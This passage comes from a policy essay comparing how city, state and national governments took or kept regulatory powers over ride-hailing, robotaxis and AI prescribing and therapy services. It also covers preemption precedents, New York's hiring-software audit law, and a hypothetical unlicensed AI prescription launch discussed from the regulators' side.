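Hung's main objection to the moratorium is that it would have stopped states from acting as testing grounds. Some recent experience supports him. Utah left a liability gap in its first prescribing contract and closed it in a later one, and Texas added a permit for driverless cars after eight years without one. Utah and Illinois are now pursuing nearly opposite policies on AI in mental health, which other states can compare.

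States may copy one another instead of trying different rules, though. Most passed much the same ride-hailing law. They also learn little from each other unless someone measures the results, and a ban like Illinois's produces no trial data.

The robotaxi cases favour letting both state and federal governments hold companies accountable. California acted against Cruise within weeks and against Waymo within days. NHTSA was slower, but it could prompt a recall when the Austin school district could not. Preemption like that in the SELF DRIVE Act could weaken state enforcement, the faster of the two checks. Hung favours a federal baseline, with waivers for states to go beyond it.

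### How Congress has handled other technologies

Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress rarely overrides state law without replacing it with a substantive federal rule. When dozens of states began considering different nutrition labels in the late 1980s, food manufacturers asked for a national rule. They got a strict one, which states could enforce but not change. The 2025 moratorium included no such federal rule, which helps explain why it failed so badly.

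Car emissions rules are an even closer precedent. California limited exhaust emissions in the early 1960s, and manufacturers at first opposed any national standard. They changed their minds when New York, Pennsylvania and others considered rules of their own. In 1967 Congress overrode state emissions rules but let California seek waivers to keep stricter ones, and the industry adapted to two standards. A driverless-car law could likewise set a national test for driving software and let California keep its own permits, although none of Latta's bills has tried this.

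Congress has also overridden a single state's law. Vermont required labels on genetically modified food, and less than a month after the requirement took effect, President Obama signed a much weaker federal law that replaced it. But about half the states had similar proposals pending, and most experts thought the labels had no scientific basis. No state AI law met both conditions in September 2025.

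The paper concludes that the best time to preempt is after conflicting laws have begun to multiply but before they become entrenched. By that standard, the 2017 driverless-car bill came too early, since hardly anyone had ridden in a robotaxi. The timing looks better now, but a political deal looks harder to reach. Past deals were between people who wanted regulation and an industry that preferred one national rule to many different ones. Uber and Waymo now want different rules, and the unions that have kept robotaxis out of several states would gain little from a national law that allowed robotaxis there.

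## What the cases share and how far they apply to AI agents

Congress has not yet replaced the arrangements that states and cities made, so the table can still compare who held each power when the service arrived, or when the first law on it passed, with who holds it in December 2026. A single name means the holder did not change. "Disputed" means city and state both claimed the power, and "company" means a city sees records only if the company agrees.

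| Service | Entry | Conditions | Data | Shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride-hailing, California | Disputed, then state | Disputed, then state | Disputed, then state | Disputed, then state |
| Ride-hailing, New York City | City | City | City | City |
| Ride-hailing, Austin | City, then state | City, then state | City, then company | City, then state |
| Ride-hailing, London | City | City | City | City |
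| Driverless taxis, London | City, then national agency with a city veto | City, then national agency | City, then national agency | City, then national agency |
| Robotaxis, California | State | State | State | State; cities can now clear an area in an emergency |
| Robotaxis, Austin | Nobody, then state | State | Company | Nobody, then state |
| Robotaxis, Nashville | Nobody | State | Company | Nobody |
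| Robotaxis, New York City | State and city | City | City | City |
| Robotaxis, Minneapolis | Unclear | Nobody | Company | Nobody |
| AI prescriptions, Utah | State | State | State | State |
| AI therapy, Illinois | State | State | State | State |

In seven of the twelve rows, no power changed hands, although some of those services are too new for that to mean much. In the other five, a higher government took powers from a city or took up powers that nobody had held. Cities gained only one small power, in California, where local officials can now order robotaxis out of an area during an emergency.

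### The government that was there first

Existing legal authority explains most of the outcomes in the table. New York City and London already licensed booked cars when Uber arrived, and they now license Uber. Utah and Illinois already decided who could practise medicine or therapy. California's utilities commission regulated booked cars before 2010, so it could regulate Uber without a new statute, and it later extended its charter-carrier rules to robotaxis.

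Austin is the clear exception, because the Texas legislature took away powers that the city was already using. New York City had no better legal protection, but its state legislature left its powers in place. Prior authority therefore determines who holds a power by default, but a city keeps that power only as long as the government above it allows.

Rosebrook compares ride-hailing with short-term rentals such as Airbnb, which also mainly affect the places where they operate. Most states took control of ride-hailing away from their cities, but by the end of 2018 only 22 had passed laws on short-term rentals, and those laws mostly left cities in charge. She explains the difference by arguing that lawmakers classify a new issue by the older government function it resembles. They came to see ride-hailing as a technology business in need of insurance rules, and states regulate insurance. Short-term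 rentals looked like land use, which cities control.

Atlanta lost its chance to set its own rules this way. When Uber arrived in mid-2012, a city committee was already revising the taxi rules and had a consultant working on a report. Uber started operating anyway, and Georgia passed a ride-hailing law in 2015 before the city had adopted new rules for either taxis or Uber.

This comparison covers only two services, which also differ in other ways. A noisy holiday let annoys neighbours who vote in city elections, while the people who lost most from ride-hailing were taxi owners and drivers, a much smaller group. The insurance label was also partly a product of lobbying, because insurance terms ran through the model bill that many states followed. AI companies may likewise find it worthwhile to lobby over labels. States will regulate an agent that prescribes medicine under almost any label,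 but an agent that screens tenants could count as housing, consumer protection or software, and each label leads to a different regulator.

### How strict the old rules were

*The politics of Uber* (Valdez, 2023) compares how strict the old rules were in New York, Madrid and Berlin. New York did not limit the number of booked cars, and by July 2017 Uber provided 289,000 trips a day there, against 277,000 for taxis. Spanish law allowed one booked-car licence for every 30 taxis, although by 2018 Uber had about one car for every five. Uber won less than a tenth of the market in Madrid. Berlin's rules made drivers return to their company's base after each trip, and Uber ended up mostly passing bookings to ordinary taxis.

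In *Regulating Uber*, Thelen (2018) argues that earlier taxi regulation does not explain how Uber fared in different countries. The United States and Germany both regulated taxis heavily, yet Uber thrived in the United States and nearly shut down in Germany. Sweden's taxi market was less regulated than America's before Uber arrived, but Sweden ended up with tighter rules.

The two scholars are probably measuring different things. Thelen compares the rules for taxis, while Valdez compares the rules for booked cars, the category Uber used in New York. Uber could enter a city with strict taxi rules if the rules for booked cars were loose. Waymo has found no similarly loose category in New York.

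Valdez's main idea is "infrastructural power", by which she means the dependence of passengers, drivers, businesses and public agencies on Uber, rather than Uber's dependence on a city's roads or airports. Where the old rules are loose, a company can grow until a new rule against it would hurt everyone who depends on it, and then use them to resist the rule. Minneapolis fits this well, since the state intervened on behalf of Uber and Lyft, which had passengers there, but has not done so for Waymo, which has none.

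New York fits less well. Valdez classed the city's 2018 rules as temporary, but the cap on cars is still in place eight years later. She argues that Uber lost in 2018 because the city turned its power against it, since so many drivers had come to depend on the company that their poor pay became a reason to act. That is plausible, but if the same power explains both Uber's win in 2015 and its loss in 2018, it would not have helped anyone predict either outcome.

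She also argues that such companies rarely leave a place, because their service is local and they want to operate everywhere. Uber left Spain, Germany and Austin but returned to all three. In Spain and Germany, courts had banned its unlicensed drivers, so it returned with licensed ones. In Austin, it returned on the day the state removed the city's rules. It had also threatened to leave Houston, which has twice Austin's population, but stayed. Leaving seems to have worked only where a higher level of government was willing to give Uber what it wanted.

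### The issue that started the fight

Thelen argues that Uber set off a different dispute in each country, and that the dispute determined who joined in. She collected 631 newspaper articles about Uber's regulation and recorded the issues and groups they covered. The taxi industry appeared in 58% of the German articles. In Sweden, the national government appeared most often, in 36% of articles, followed by the tax authorities, in 28%. In the United States, city governments appeared most often, in 28%.

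In Germany the fight was about unfair competition. The taxi trade had three national associations, and taxi companies went to court, where a judge banned Uber's unlicensed service nationwide about five months after it started. Uber had not had time to recruit many drivers, so it had few satisfied customers to mobilise. In Sweden the fight was about tax. Taxi firms, unions and tax officials agreed that Uber's drivers should pay the same taxes as everyone else. The government closed the unlicensed service but adjusted its taxi rules so that Uber could continue with licensed drivers. American disputes went to city councils and state legislatures, where Uber could set passengers against an unpopular taxi monopoly.

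New York is a fairly good test of this. Uber won there in 2015 and lost in 2018 under the same licensing law, and by 2018 drivers' incomes had become part of the argument. But the growing number of cars would have strengthened the city's case whichever issue was being argued.

The issue can also change depending on who decides it. Austin's voters considered fingerprint checks for drivers and sided with the city, while Texas legislators heard about a patchwork of local rules and sided with Uber. In London the issue was Uber's honesty with its regulator, and magistrates decided it. Thelen's account fits nearly all these cases, but mostly in hindsight. Nobody in Utah could have used it to predict whether the argument over AI prescriptions would be about patient safety, doctors' incomes or access to care. Newspaper articles are also better evidence of what reporters noticed than of who had influence.

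### Companies that break the rules first

*Disrupting Regulation, Regulating Disruption* describes a pattern in which a newcomer ignores the existing rules without getting them repealed, and lawmakers then write separate rules for it, largely on terms it finds acceptable. Established companies remain subject to the old rules. The article calls this "challenger capture" because the newcomer, rather than the established trade, captures the regulators. California and Texas fit the pattern closely.

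New York and London do not fit the pattern of unlicensed entry. Uber entered New York in May 2011 under the existing rules for booked cars and, as Valdez notes, never offered its unlicensed service there. In London it obtained an operator's licence.

In the later cases, governments seem to have written separate rules without companies breaking the law first. Texas wrote rules for driverless cars before it had a commercial robotaxi service, and Utah did much the same for Doctronic by contract. Expecting AI companies to break the law first, as Uber did, would have been wrong in the cases closest to AI agents.

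In *Regulatory Entrepreneurship* (2017), the law professors Elizabeth Pollman and Jordan Barry study companies for which changing the law is a "material part of the business plan" (quoted in Valdez). This describes Uber. It also describes Waymo and Doctronic, since neither can grow much without new law or an official promise not to enforce existing law. Uber could start without permission because its drivers bore much of the legal risk, whereas Waymo would have risked its own fleet and Doctronic its doctors' licences.

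Pollman and Barry's idea explains why companies spend so heavily on lobbying and referendums, but not who wins. Uber wanted to change the rules in both Austin and New York and got very different results.

### What carries over to AI agents

A car has to be in the city it serves, so a police officer can stop it, ticket it or have it towed, and the people stuck behind it know where to complain. An AI agent that renews prescriptions can run on a computer anywhere, and a bad renewal harms one patient in private, perhaps weeks later. So a city can't use its easiest means of enforcement or argue that the agent causes congestion. Some agents will still leave something local to inspect. If an agent manages rental flats and ignores a broken boiler, a housing inspector can visit the flat.

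The power to demand data matters more with AI agents than it did with taxis. People notice a stalled robotaxi and report it, but no passer-by will notice that a chatbot failed to ask a patient about side effects. The software can, however, record every question it asks and every answer it receives, which no taxi driver ever did. A regulator that can demand those records will know far more about an AI prescriber than any taxi commission knew about its drivers, but without them it will know almost nothing.

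Officials could also pose as patients thousands of times at little cost, but this would work only if the company had no equivalent of Uber's Greyball.

Doctors are better organised than American taxi owners were, and they sit on the boards that advise on or control their licensing. That has helped them only a little so far, since Utah's medical board won changes to the prescribing pilot but could not stop it. In other kinds of work there may be no organised opponent. People rejected by hiring software usually don't know one another, and may not know that software was involved.

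Uber needed time to build up loyal users, because passengers would not open the app until there were enough drivers nearby. The German taxi trade won partly by going to court during that period. An AI agent needs no drivers, so a company with a popular chatbot could offer prescription renewals to all its users on the same day. If a court took five months to act, people would already rely on the service by then. Their loyalty might be weaker, though, because someone who renews a prescription four times a year has less reason to write to a legislator than someone who takes an Uber to work.

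The best reason to expect a different outcome for AI agents than for Uber is that some agents need another person's cooperation to finish the job. A pharmacist can refuse to fill a prescription, and a bank can hold up a payment. An Uber ride needed only a driver, a passenger, and the companies that carried the app and the payment. Even so, those companies were enough to block Uber in Spain, where passengers could no longer open the app or pay by card after a Madrid court ruled against it in December 2014. No one like a pharmacist has to approve what a therapy chatbot says, so it is closer to Uber's position than a prescribing agent is.

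### A launch without permission

Suppose a company starts renewing prescriptions in New York City without asking permission, as Uber started offering rides in San Francisco in 2010. Patients photograph a pill bottle and answer some questions, and the software sends a renewal to their pharmacy. Several people could stop it, some much faster than others. The times here are rough estimates, based where possible on how quickly governments acted in the earlier cases.

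Pharmacies could act as a check that Uber never faced. A pharmacist could act within hours, and an order from software alone should fail at the counter because federal law requires one from a licensed practitioner. If a large pharmacy chain noticed a pattern of such orders, it could refuse the company's orders in all its branches.

But the company would probably find a doctor willing to lend their name to renewals they hadn't read, and the pharmacist would see an ordinary prescription. Uber's fraudulent drivers in London fooled passengers in much the same way. The trick would be obvious only from the doctor's total renewals. A doctor who renewed 2,000 prescriptions in an eight-hour day would be spending about 14 seconds on each, but no single pharmacist would see all 2,000.

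State officials have the strongest powers. They could treat the service as the unlicensed practice of medicine, send a warning letter within days and ask a court for an order within weeks. California's experience suggests the letter alone would do little, since Uber, Lyft and SideCar all kept operating after receiving theirs.

The doctor is a better target than the company. States can generally suspend a medical licence quickly if patients are in danger. Uber had thousands of drivers, so punishing one hardly mattered, but an agent might depend on one or two doctors. Suspending their licences would stop every renewal in their names. The company could look for replacements, but recruiting them would be harder after the first suspension.

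City officials could not suspend the company's city licence, because it would not have one, but they could use consumer law. New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces a ban on deceptive or unconscionable trade practices. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a warning from the law firm WilmerHale to its clients, the department can send a cease-and-desist notice or issue a subpoena. If the company will not settle, the department can ask a state court to order it to stop, refund customers and pay penalties. A notice might take days and a court order weeks or months.

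The city could call the company deceptive if it told customers that a doctor reviewed each renewal, but would have much more trouble if the company openly advertised an unlicensed AI. The department cannot challenge a practice as unconscionable until it has completed a long rulemaking process. The UNCAP Act, a bill introduced in the city council on 12 November 2026, would remove that requirement. The mayor has also given the department more money and staff, and its commissioner, Sam Levine, previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The city would probably draw public attention to the practice quickly, which might alert the state. The company might reply that regulating medicine is the state's business, an argument like the one Uber made to cities in California.

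Federal regulators could stop the service everywhere, but probably not soon. The Food and Drug Administration could treat the software as an unapproved medical device, although it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's pilot. In the Austin school-bus case, Waymo decided to file a recall more than six weeks after federal regulators opened their investigation. The process could take much longer if a company contested every step.

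Rivals might move faster than any of these governments. A cooperative of taxi companies got Uber banned in Germany. A telehealth company that pays doctors to review its prescription renewals would have a similar grievance against a competitor that uses an AI agent instead, though an American court might not act as quickly as the German one did.

The company would probably fail within days without a doctor, but with one it might run for months in New York and longer elsewhere, because each state would have to act separately. Uber opened one city at a time, whereas this company could launch its software in 50 states on the same morning, then withdraw only from those that objected or offer to negotiate with them. It might well hope for a settlement like the ones that kept Uber, Lyft and SideCar running in California in 2013.

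### New York's law on hiring software

New York City has already tried to regulate AI without the power to withhold a licence. City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers software that helps employers choose whom to hire or promote. The city enacted it in December 2021, and its rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023). An independent auditor must test the software for bias every year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the software. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

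The audit compares how often the software selects people of each sex and race. If the software passes 50% of men and 35% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 35 ÷ 50, or 0.7. Under a federal rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law sets no minimum, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the software, unless someone sued under a different law.

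For *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of the law's first months, 155 students acted as job seekers and looked up 391 employers. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates, or about 5% and 3%. Employers without them were not necessarily breaking the law, since some may not use the software and others may use it in a way the law does not cover.

An employer is covered only if it relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a different conclusion. So two employers could buy the same product and only one would need an audit. Each employer decides whether it is covered, and nobody outside can check. The researchers call this situation, in which a missing audit cannot be counted as a violation, "null compliance".

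Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. Employers with worse results had good reason not to publish. At $1,500 a day, a single continuing violation would cost at most $547,500 a year, and according to the study, a discrimination lawsuit could cost much more. The law may therefore have encouraged employers to withhold the poor results it was meant to expose.

New York City also enforced its AI hiring law badly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75% of the auditors' test calls about hiring software to the city's 311 helpline never reached it. Department staff found one problem in 32 published audits, while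 the state's auditors found at least 17 possible problems in the same 32. The staff had not consulted the city's technology office. The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better training and demonstrations of the software.

The taxi commission in the same city knows exactly how many for-hire vehicles it regulates, because each one needs a licence. DCWP has no comparable list of employers that use hiring software. Licensing lets a city refuse or punish operators, but its most underrated benefit may be that the city knows whom it is regulating.

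The council could have got such a list without a licence by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses hiring software, and to file its audit in a public register instead of somewhere on its own website. It could also have defined which software the law covers by what that software does, leaving less for the employer to interpret. A state could have made the same drafting mistakes. The law has another problem that a licence would not have solved. The city can regulate employers within its borders, but most of them rent the software from developers elsewhere, and an auditor hired by the employer often cannot see how it works or what data it was trained on.

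New York's efforts continued in October 2026, when the city council held its first citywide hearing on AI, with technology companies and former AI researchers among the witnesses. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that the administration's strategy relies on enforcing existing city laws. The council was considering ten AI measures. Tomkowitz (2026), in *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, testimony for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, questioned whether they were necessary now that New York State has its own law on advanced AI models, the RAISE Act. This objection is weak for bills about how businesses use AI, because a law about how companies build advanced models does little for a job applicant or a shopper.

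The council has since banned companies from using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same thing. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* describes this as the second such ban by an American city. The ban should be easier to enforce than Local Law 144, because it forbids a practice outright and an inspector can test for it by having two people shop for the same item. A seller could still claim that the prices differed for another reason, and the department would need its subpoena power to check that claim.

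### Limits of the comparison

The twelve rows are less evidence than they seem because they are not independent. The four ride-hailing rows are mainly about Uber, and the five American robotaxi rows are mainly about Waymo, so two companies account for nine rows. The laws are also connected. Texas placed robotaxi companies under the ride-hailing law it had passed for Uber, and many states followed the same model bill. If one company had made different mistakes, or one state had drafted its law differently, several rows might have changed together.

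Most of the cases are also American, and in the United States companies often asked a state to override a city because they expected lighter rules. Spain and Germany show that a higher government can be the stricter one. Spain's limit on booked cars came from national law, and in April 2018 the government wrote it into a statute, which made it harder to challenge. The politics may differ again in some poorer countries because, as Thelen notes, passengers who fear kidnapping or taxi hijacking often see Uber as the safer choice.

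The scholars based their explanations on ride-hailing, so the ride-hailing cases are a weak test of those explanations. The robotaxi and medical cases are a better test, but the medical ones are less than two years old, and nobody has yet tried an AI prescriber in a state that had clearly refused to allow one.

Companies and governments also learn from earlier disputes. Waymo applied for permits in places where Uber might have launched without them, and Utah learned from its first prescribing contract. The next company can study these cases before it chooses where to launch, and a state that wants to keep it out can study them too.
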